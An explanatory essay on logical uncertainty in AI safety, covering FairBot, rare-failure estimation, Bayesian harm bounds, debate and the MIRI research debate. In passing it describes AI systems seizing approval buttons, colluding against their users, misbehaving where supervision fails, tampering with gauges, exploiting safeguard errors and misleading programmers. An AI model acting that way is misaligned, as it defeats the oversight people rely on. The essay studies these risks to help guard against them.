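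If so, the AI engineer faces the ordinary alignment problem of training a system to have the intended goals. Wyeth reasons that if people can align the first AI engineer that is more intelligent than they are, it should be able to align its own successor by similar means. He adds that people must first succeed in aligning that engineer, so they cannot simply hand the problem to AI. An aligned engineer might one day be able to write a self-improving program of the old kind, but it would have no reason to rush and do so unsafely. People would be better off if a misaligned engineer did not know how to make such a program share its goals.

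This makes the Löbian obstacle much less urgent, because an engineer that trains and tests its successor never seeks the impossible proof. But bounded reasoning is still part of the problem. The engineer cannot fully check the claim "This training run produced a safe system", and overconfidence about it could do enormous harm. A method that worked on one generation might also fail on a more capable one. Wyeth and Demski both think the first step, from people to AI, matters most. They differ mainly over whether a theory of trust between bounded reasoners would help with it.

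### When the goal is a calculation nobody can finish

Soares described the whole AI problem as one of logical uncertainty. In his description, a function takes a system's next action and returns how good the universe will be as a result. The system has to find an action that gives a high value, though it can't compute the function.

In 2012, Christiano suggested making a goal of this kind precise through indirect normativity. The designers specify a process for working out what people value and define the goal as whatever that process would conclude. In his version, the process is a mathematically described thought experiment in which a person with practically unlimited time and computing power thinks about what is good and then writes down a rule for scoring outcomes. The description fixes the result just as the definition of pi fixes its digits, but nobody can run the calculation, so the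 system has to act on its best guess about the result.

The attraction of defining a system's goal by the result of a mathematical calculation is that the system cannot tamper with the result. *Embedded Agency* describes an alternative, a button that people press when they approve of what the system does. If the system's goal is to have the button pressed, seizing the button is an even better strategy than pleasing people, whereas seizing it would not change the result of a calculation.

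The drawback is that a reasoning error can make the system wrong about which goals to pursue. Suppose a town asks a system to manage a nearby valley as the residents would choose after a thousand years of careful thought. Flooding the valley to make a reservoir is worth 10 if they would approve and −100 if they would not, while leaving it alone is worth 0. The system should flood the valley only if it is more than about 91% confident that they would approve. If the evidence supports 80% but the system is 99% confident, it floods the valley, at an expected loss of 12.

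The arithmetic is the same as for the valve schedule, but the error is harder to correct. A burst pipe shows the controller that its estimate was wrong, but nobody will finish the thousand years of thought, so no result can show that this estimate was wrong. If the residents protest, an overconfident system may conclude that they haven't thought for long enough. Testers can't measure its calibration on the real question either, only on shorter versions, such as predicting what residents will decide after a day's discussion.

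A system can behave well without knowing the exact result. It can be almost certain that the residents would not choose to drown, and where it is unsure, it can leave the valley dry and ask them. So a weak but calibrated reasoner can be safe here too, provided it has a harmless option. Searching through many plans makes this harder. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a system can use its beliefs to foresee problems with plans it selected because they looked good according to those same beliefs. They think human judgement is certainly not good enough to do this.

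### FairBot and the cost of a short search

A system may also need to predict another program. Suppose two automated controllers run the power supplies of neighbouring cities. During a shortage, each can share its reserve or keep it. The table gives the hours of blackout in each city.

| | City B shares | City B keeps its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| City A shares | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 8, B: 0 |
| City A keeps its reserve | A: 0, B: 8 | A: 5, B: 5 |

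This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which keeping the reserve counts as defecting.

The outcome can change if the controllers can read each other's source code. A simple rule is to share only with a program whose code is identical, but then even a difference in formatting would prevent cooperation. Levine describes a better design, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "both cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which makes P true. This conditional is itself provable from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem P is provable too.

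A real FairBot can't search for proofs forever. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch analysed a version that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem. If the controllers need a limit of two million symbols but stop at one million, both keep their reserves, and each city has five hours of blackout instead of one.

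A single weak controller is enough to cause this. If B's search is too short, B keeps its reserve. A then cannot prove that B will share, however long A searches, so A keeps its reserve too. A longer search can take a lot of computation, as it did for MIRI's inductively coherent algorithm, so a practical FairBot would need a more efficient method than trying every possible proof.

FairBot's failure is safe in one respect. If its axioms prove only truths, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a short search cannot leave its own city with eight hours of blackout. Mutual defection still causes five hours of blackout, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the cities can endure. Between automated weapons, mutual defection could mean war.

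Other methods don't need a proof. In one that Levine describes, each program simulates the other and responds to the result, but occasionally acts without simulating, so the chain of simulations ends. If each program skips the simulation 5% of the time, the chain averages about 20 programs.

A controller could also act on a probability. Suppose it knows that if it keeps its reserve, the other controller will too, which means five hours of blackout. Sharing is then better if the chance that the other also shares is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the controller correctly estimates that chance at 90%, sharing leads to an average of 1.7 hours of blackout. But if it estimates 90% when the correct figure is 30%, sharing leads to an average of 5.9 hours, which is worse than never cooperating. Without requiring proof, the controller can cooperate sooner, but it can be exploited if it is overconfident.

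Better reasoning does not always make such programs safer for people. Levine warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways people could not detect. If two such agents needed a long proof before they could trust each other, limiting them to a short search for it would protect the people they work for.

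## Safety methods that depend on estimating computations

Several proposed safeguards are bounded reasoners, like the systems they are meant to keep safe. They estimate how often a network will fail, how likely an action is to cause harm, or whether a long argument is sound, and they have to produce an estimate before anyone could finish the full calculation. A weak safeguard can fail to prevent harm even if the system it guards reasons well. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate danger, and on what it does when it can't reach an answer.

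### Failures too rare to test for

The weights of a trained neural network determine its output on every input, apart from any randomness its software adds. Nobody can test every input, so people who know all the weights can still be uncertain how often the network will fail. This is logical uncertainty, and testers usually reduce it by running the network on a random sample of inputs.

Suppose a network fails on one input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If people then use the network a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

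Failures that are rare in testing can also become common in use, for instance when attackers look for inputs that cause them. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns that a system trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where it expects supervision to fail.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the problem low-probability estimation. Given a network M, a distribution D of inputs and a test C that returns 1 for a failure, the task is to estimate

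$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

when it is too small for random sampling. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops ways to predict a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

They studied small language models with one, two or four layers. As a stand-in for a failure, they used the model predicting a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token came up. Then they picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

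### Searching for failures and extrapolating to them

Two of their four methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution p, and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

Suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase, and the network fails on half of those inputs, so the true failure rate is one in two million. The tester draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution in which half contain the phrase, and about 250 of them cause failures. She has made the phrase 500,000 times as common, so she divides the observed rate of 25% by 500,000 and gets one in two million.

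This works only if she finds the phrase. If she misses a second phrase that is just as rare and makes the network fail every time, the true rate is three times her estimate. Wu and Hilton automated the search by computing which changes to an input would most raise the model's score for the chosen token.

The other two methods record the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to extreme ones, instead of looking for failures. One of them, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion combinations.

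For example, suppose the network fails only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme one time in 10,000. Six or seven records will have an extreme first part, and about as many an extreme second part. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations then count as failures, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. But if the second part is extreme in 1% of the cases where the first is, the true rate is one in a million, so the estimate is 100 times too low.

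In the experiments, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted better extrapolation methods, because a search can fail even when estimation is easy. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but one can treat the output as random, as with a distant digit of pi, and give the string a probability of 1 in $2^{256}$.

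Even a good estimate of this kind has limited value for safety. If someone designed a network to fail on one such string and recorded an input that produces it, they could cause the failure at any time.

The experiments are also far from the cases people worry about. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, so most of the inputs were not meaningful text. A developer who feared a single output token could block it, but a dangerous plan would probably involve a long series of outputs.

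### An estimate of zero

If a search finds no failures, importance sampling estimates the probability of failure as exactly zero. A developer who took this estimate literally would conclude that the network never fails, even though the search may have missed some failures. If she then released the network, the safeguard would have failed by understating the risk.

Wu and Hilton scored estimates in a way that reflects this. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

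$$r-\ln r-1.$$

The penalty is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Each method's estimates were adjusted to avoid infinite penalties, using the known probabilities of other tokens.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that testers of a real system would not have these known probabilities, since those are what they are trying to find. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

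They also propose a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, nine stages are enough to reach a one-in-a-billion event. The estimator works with the network's internal values and relies on a simplified description of how they vary, so it can be biased if that description is wrong.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, the new method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition could do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily, because in practice it tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. A tester deciding whether to release a dangerous system might therefore sensibly choose it, even though it is less accurate.

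### What the Alignment Research Center has found since

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

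This shortcut relies on the three conditions being independent. If a single kind of rare input triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's matching sampling principle is, roughly, the conjecture that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation must be no larger than some fixed multiple of the network's size. Matching sampling would not be enough to estimate the rates of rare failures. With 10,000 runs, sampling typically misjudges a one-in-a-million rate by about one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate itself. ARC expects its algorithms to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit.

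Without the explanation, an estimator of this kind can be far too low. ARC describes a function whose average output is 0 by a rough analysis. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the function returns 1 on all of them. Sampling would suggest the average is about 1, but ARC's estimator should return $100/2^n$, where n is the length of an input in bits, because no known explanation connects the inputs it tried to the rest. If a 1 means a catastrophe and the inputs are 100 bits long, the estimator gives a probability below $10^{-28}$ to something that may happen every time. ARC believes that a short explanation exists if the function really does always return 1, but someone would still have to find it. A careful tester would also use ordinary sampling, which would quickly catch this case.

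Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reached part of their goal with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which covers simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values in each layer, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as a million samples require, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%.

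The algorithm relies on random weights and does not track the patterns that training creates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not yet extended it to trained networks, and much work remains. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models that still lack a full explanation despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters, while the largest current models have trillions.

A finished network may also hide its structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record its structure as it forms. The ARC researcher who wrote the article admits that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

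ARC ultimately wants developers to train networks to have a low estimated probability of catastrophe. This would make underestimates more dangerous, because training can lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors as well as by making the network safer. Similarly, a search through many plans favours those that the system has overrated. The estimator would have to stay accurate even on networks trained to lower its estimates.

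In 2026, ARC's returning executive director wrote in *returning to arc* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

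### Bounding the probability of harm

A safeguard can instead check each action just before the system takes it, so that it has to estimate only what that action would do in that situation, not how the network behaves on every possible input.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. A safeguard that always uses the highest probability of harm under any of the theories cannot underestimate the risk. But it will reject many harmless actions, because almost any action is likely to cause harm according to at least one theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave out theories that the evidence has made implausible. They measure plausibility by a theory's posterior, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after taking the data into account.

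To find the bound, the safeguard ranks the theories from the most to the least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the bound is ever too low. If α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

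$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\text{theories kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory})$$

for every action at every step. Logical induction gives no comparable guarantee for a particular day. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data that come independently from one unchanging source, but it holds only after some unknown amount of data.

Suppose three theories were equally likely at first, and the data have led to these posteriors:

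| Theory | Posterior | Posterior as a share of the total down to this row | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 8.2% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 60% |

If the operator wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. With α at 1.6%, the safeguard keeps all three theories and the bound is 60%. If the operator allows at most a 5% chance of harm, the safeguard rejects the action. The average of the three predictions, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.45%, so a safeguard that used the average would approve the action.

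The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list, with a starting probability that is not too small. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 5 in 100 million. The safeguard would then keep theories with hardly any support and might reject nearly everything.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with only 1,024 theories. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and an unusually high reward set off an explosion that ended the game. The safeguard rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, so explosions were frequent. It rejected almost every option when α was near 0, which kept the agent safe but left it with little reward. If the safeguard rejected all ten options, the game ended. A real system could also stop if it ran out of time to compute a bound, provided its designers treated a missing bound as a rejection and stopping was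 harmless.

The experiment also included a safeguard that used the true probabilities. Many explosions still happened when it allowed a 10% risk per action. At that risk, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion, so an exact estimate is little help if the limit isn't based on how often the system will act.

### When the posterior is only approximate

For a realistic set of theories, nobody can compute all the predictions that Bayes' rule requires. The safeguard must therefore approximate the posterior, and the theorem does not apply to the approximation.

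A small error in a posterior can change the safeguard's decision. Suppose that in the example above, the approximation gives theory C a posterior of 1.5% instead of 2%. C then falls below the 1.6% cut-off, so the safeguard drops it. The bound falls from 60% to 2%, and the safeguard approves the action. The reverse error, keeping a theory that the safeguard should have dropped, can only raise the bound and reduce usefulness somewhat.

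Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly. They list correcting its errors as an open problem, and they worry that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimate.

One candidate for the approximation is the GFlowNet, a network trained to produce hypotheses in proportion to their probability. A designer would like to know how good the approximation is, but AISI lists the evaluation of GFlowNets as an unsolved problem. Nobody knows an efficient way to measure how closely a GFlowNet matches the correct distribution when that distribution is hard to sample from.

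### Debates about arguments nobody can check in full

Some AI outputs, such as a large piece of software, are too complex for a person to check. In AI debate, a method that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, one system defends an answer and another attacks it. They narrow their disagreement to a small point that a person can judge, and training rewards the system that the person sides with.

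A dishonest debater can avoid refutation by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a number N is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no factors in any of ten ranges, which together cover every number between 1 and N. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which one to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have found it in experiments as well as in theory.

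Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. At each step, the prover gains if it correctly names the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

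In the example, suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true while also stating that exactly one of them is false, so it can remain certain that N is not prime. Since the prover can't locate the factor either, it gains nothing on average by claiming that 90% is too high or too low. In this case, calibration is enough for the estimator even though it is a weak reasoner.

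Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that can do this in general, using somewhat more computing power than the prover. The computing power the estimator needs grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so a practical debate has to split each claim into only a few parts.

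If the estimator has too little computing power, the prover may be able to predict when the estimator will give a false claim too high a probability, and use that error to win with a false answer. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions. A prover that lied on one question in a million would lose almost nothing, so debate does not prevent rare failures.

### The assumption that arguments are stable

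An unsure estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, which defeats false arguments but can also defeat correct ones that depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover will win, but only in cases where it can answer the subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's correct answer is changed with probability at most ε.

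Suppose four out of six studies found that a drug works, and we conclude that a majority support it. If one of those four, chosen at random, turns out to be flawed, only three studies still support the drug, which is not a majority. Each of the four had a 1/4 chance of being the flawed one, and the conclusion was certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof with six steps that must all be correct, a 1/6 chance of an error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 6.

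The difference grows with each level of the debate. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, it is 1/256 for the studies and 1/1,296 for the proof. The estimator has to be precise enough to detect such a small reward, and the computing it needs grows with the square of that precision. By this measure, the proof requires about 26 times as much computing as the studies.

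If the prover has no sufficiently stable argument, the debate rejects its answer even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since an honest estimator can beat false arguments without it. The lack of a stable argument is therefore safe wherever rejecting a correct answer does no harm. They also show that developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked, assuming it has reached the kind of equilibrium their theorem describes.

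The method is still mainly theoretical. The July 2026 version of the paper notes that an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition.

### Proofs with a fallback

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of safeguard called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as unsafe, and a verifier that checks the system's proposed actions against both. The verifier might prove that an action is safe, or that its probability of causing harm is below some limit.

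For example, the water network's controller could be required to prove every hour that its plan for the next hour will keep the pressure within limits. If it finds no proof in time, a simple backup controller takes over. Failing to find a proof does no harm as long as the backup is safe in that situation.

Some proofs lack this protection because they give only an asymptotic guarantee about an estimate of the risk, and the estimate may still be far too low when the verifier has to decide.

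Critics object that even a perfect proof covers only the model and the specification. Andrew Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but nobody could prove that the lander would land. The water controller might prove its plan safe on the assumption that every pipe can withstand a pressure of 10 bar. If one pipe has corroded and fails at 7 bar, it can burst even though the proof is valid. A faster verifier would only have found the same proof sooner. The specification can also have gaps, so if it covers pressure but not water quality, a plan that lets sewage into the supply could pass.

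Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. The controller's model could give each pipe a range of failure pressures, from 6 to 10 bar, and the verifier would accept only plans that are safe over the whole range. A monitor could also compare the real pressure with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they diverge. These measures would prevent the burst at 7 bar, though the controller could prove fewer plans safe. They would not help with a pipe that fails at 5 bar and shows no earlier sign of weakness.

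In 2024, Bengio and colleagues considered it an open question whether anyone could carry out the programme. One obstacle is that a verifier needs a precise specification, but people mostly describe harm in ordinary language. AISI is looking for tools that would let people formalise these descriptions piece by piece, along with the reasoning that connects the pieces.

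## Whether designers need a theory of bounded reasoning

A designer can accept that a weak reasoner may be safe and still worry about building a strong one. MIRI's researchers argued that people could not make a very capable system safe without a theory of good bounded reasoning. They mainly feared a system that reasons extremely well by methods its makers do not understand. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called for designers to know how to build agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

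### Taylor's five steps

According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor wrote up the main motivations for highly reliable agent design. An earlier post explained why MIRI and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different research.

Taylor divides an AI system's reasoning into top-level reasoning, which designers understand, and the subsystem reasoning that the top level produces, which designers by default do not understand. In AlphaGo, the top level includes the search through possible moves and the procedure for training the neural network. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network does to suggest a move, which might include predicting where the move leads.

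Another of Taylor's examples is a system that breeds game-playing programs by combining the ones with the highest scores. The designers understand the breeding, but not how the winning programs choose their moves. She expects that, with enough computing power, the programs' reasoning will overwhelm the simple procedure that produced them.

Her argument is about good consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by working out their consequences, and doing it well. It also uses MIRI's term "pivotal act", an act large enough to change the course of events for good, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI system. The argument has five steps:

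1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will use good consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, its designers will not produce such reasoning at the top level.
3. So the first systems capable of a pivotal act will have it only in their subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
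5. So the first systems capable of a pivotal act will have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

Suppose engineers train a network to run a city's water supply and reward it for steady pressure. They understand the training procedure but not the method the network learns for planning days ahead. Its plans may aim at steady pressure or at steady readings on the pressure gauges. Both aims would have earned the same reward in training, but tampering with the gauges would serve only the second.

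Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on steps 1, 2 and 4. Someone who thought these three were independent and each 80% likely to be true would give the conclusion a probability of about 51%.

Logical uncertainty matters only to step 2. Taylor believes that step mainly because nobody has a theory of good reasoning even in principle. For example, there is no theory of logical uncertainty or of models that describe the world at several levels. She doubts that anyone will develop these theories without a special effort, since theory usually lags behind practice.

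Logical uncertainty therefore matters less to this argument than MIRI's agenda suggests. Even with a complete theory of it, designers would still lack the other missing theories. Such a theory would also not address step 4, for which Taylor offers little support. She also accepts that a system with excellent top-level reasoning would still need the right objective.

### Four ways to avoid the catastrophe

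Taylor describes four ways out:

- People could do the consequentialist reasoning themselves and use AI only as a tool. She worries that this would take a great deal of human labour, and that people would reason less well than a superintelligent system.
- The methods that designers already understand might stay more powerful than anything in the subsystems.
- Researchers could find a simple core of good reasoning and make sure that developers build AI around it. This is the purpose of highly reliable agent design.
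- Researchers could learn to align a "messy" system whose best reasoning is in a subsystem. Christiano's research had this aim.

Taylor's best evidence that designers might manage without a theory of bounded reasoning is Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo uses to look ahead. The rules of Go and the position on the board already determine who wins with perfect play, but no computer can work it out. The program samples possible continuations, spends more time on the promising ones, and uses the results to estimate how good each move is. Taylor pointed out that this method handles part of the problem of logical uncertainty without a full formal theory, and that the lack of one had caused no trouble so far. She thought future algorithms might handle larger parts in the same way.

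MIRI had a strong intuition that they would not, and Taylor wrote that she was somewhat confused about the details. Go is an unusually easy case. The program has the exact rules, and every game ends with a known winner, so errors in its estimates show up quickly. A system that wrongly estimates that a dam will survive its new operating plan may never have a chance to correct the error. Tree search shows that engineers can handle logical uncertainty in one narrow field without a theory, but it is weak evidence about fields where feedback is late or missing.

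Taylor also admitted that nobody had clearly argued for studying good reasoning through MIRI's chosen topics. Researchers could instead study how to train systems that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. She thought the focus on problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

### What Soares thought the theory was for

In the discussion of Taylor's account, Soares said he did not think designers needed the theory to build a powerful system. He believed that good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, and that people who understand it will be better able to build systems whose important reasoning is transparent. He would be less worried "by a decent margin" if nobody could build a highly capable system without this understanding. But he expected developers to find ways to do so, and thought the resulting systems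 would be much harder to align.

Another participant agreed that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, but expected their reasoning to be a pile of hacks with no simple, complete description. If that is right, the core that MIRI hoped to find may not exist.

Soares gave his fullest defence of the programme in reply to Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent more than 100 hours with his colleagues trying to write a detailed case for the research, but no version captured MIRI's views well or persuaded them. He gave a simpler case instead, which holds that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. It also holds that designers who lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason will make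 many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.

Soares mostly accepted this summary but rephrased the last point. He meant mistakes that look small early in the design but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking that it will fit can overwrite neighboring memory, and attackers still exploit this decades later.

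He did not expect most serious flaws to cause a catastrophe. A flawed design would most likely fail to work, or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. If a careful team failed, he thought the two most likely reasons were that it could not build a generally capable system at all, or that it could see its system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

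Soares also wrote that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face both logical and empirical uncertainty. He expected a broad understanding of such reasoning to help people direct it at the right objectives. With a theory of empirical uncertainty only, designers would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error. He wrote that MIRI was not picturing a concrete failure caused by developers' ignorance of logical uncertainty.

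A reader asked Soares which foreseeable failures the research would address. He listed several, such as a system that misleads its programmers because their false beliefs would serve its objective. But he said there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure, and that the research should help with many failures at once.

This makes his position hard to test. His position also differs from the claim that a system will do harm because it is certain of something it has not worked out. A system with perfectly calibrated probabilities about every calculation could still mislead its programmers, and a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent this only if it helped people see the system's goals.

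The example of C only partly supports Soares. The choice was damaging and hard to reverse, as he said. But programmers used what they learned from failures in use, not a general theory of programming, to limit the damage. Whether AI developers can learn the same way depends on whether they can recover from the early failures.

### Dewey's assessment

Dewey agreed with much of the case. He thought that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system if they have no description of its workings that makes them confident it is aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply one. He gave rough credences:

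| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to early advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| Mature results would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Other research looks more promising, especially on learning to reason from people | About 75% |
| Mature results would significantly help, given the other research | About 10% |

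He thought the last figure should guide decisions. He also warned that some parts of his assessment were very likely wrong, since colleagues and MIRI staff had already disputed many of them.

Dewey's main objection was to what he called the complete axiomatic approach, which tries to describe some aspect of reasoning fully with a set of principles. He had found no case where such a description helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest examples were Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, an idealised agent that combines this theory with planning and would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

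He saw two further obstacles. Practical systems could only approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The theory might also use the wrong concepts. One could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, but that description might reveal nothing about how the network works or fails.

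Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the example of Bayes' rule, which machine learning researchers use to justify and choose practical methods that approximate it. He hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

Dewey also took the lack of support from most AI researchers as evidence against the programme. He knew this kind of evidence could mislead, since he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But some philosophers had examined that work seriously and convinced him of its value, and he knew of nothing similar for the AI research.

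He instead favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He hoped that such systems would also recognise unfamiliar situations, low confidence and high stakes, and check with people before acting. The same combination of calibration and a harmless option makes a weak reasoner safe.

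A system would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system that starts roughly right will ask people what to do and not manipulate them, which gives them a chance to correct it.

Dewey expected that if not knowing the theory exposed people to many unknown problems, some would show up in earlier, less dangerous systems. Researchers could then turn to the theory. He acknowledged that a few kinds of failure appear only in very capable systems, so this warning might come too late.

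He conceded that logical uncertainty was one of the parts of MIRI's programme that might turn out to be necessary for reliability, even for systems that learn from people. He thought this unlikely, but considered it the main way his preferred approach might come to depend on MIRI's.

One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had scrutinised it. Christiano replied that it was also more concrete, which made it easier to criticise, and that MIRI's approach would face many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems like those of machine learning systems. If so, a designer who replaced a neural network with a logical inductor would have a better theory but still have to solve the original safety problem.

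### Four cases for the research

Part of the difficulty is that supporters of the programme have made different claims for it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four:

- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research is more important.
- **Deconfusion.** People have little hope of aligning advanced AI while they are so confused about agency, logical uncertainty and similar concepts. Even an inexact theory might clear up enough of the confusion.
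- **Precise specification.** Researchers can find a theory exact enough to build at least one safe, highly capable system from the ground up.
- **Prediction.** Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do, however its makers built it.

Engineers with a precise specification could build one water controller they understood, whereas an inspector with a predictive theory could assess any controller on the market. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the prediction case, though the AI safety researcher John Wentworth had. MIRI's staff mostly made the deconfusion case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compared aligning AI without such understanding to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

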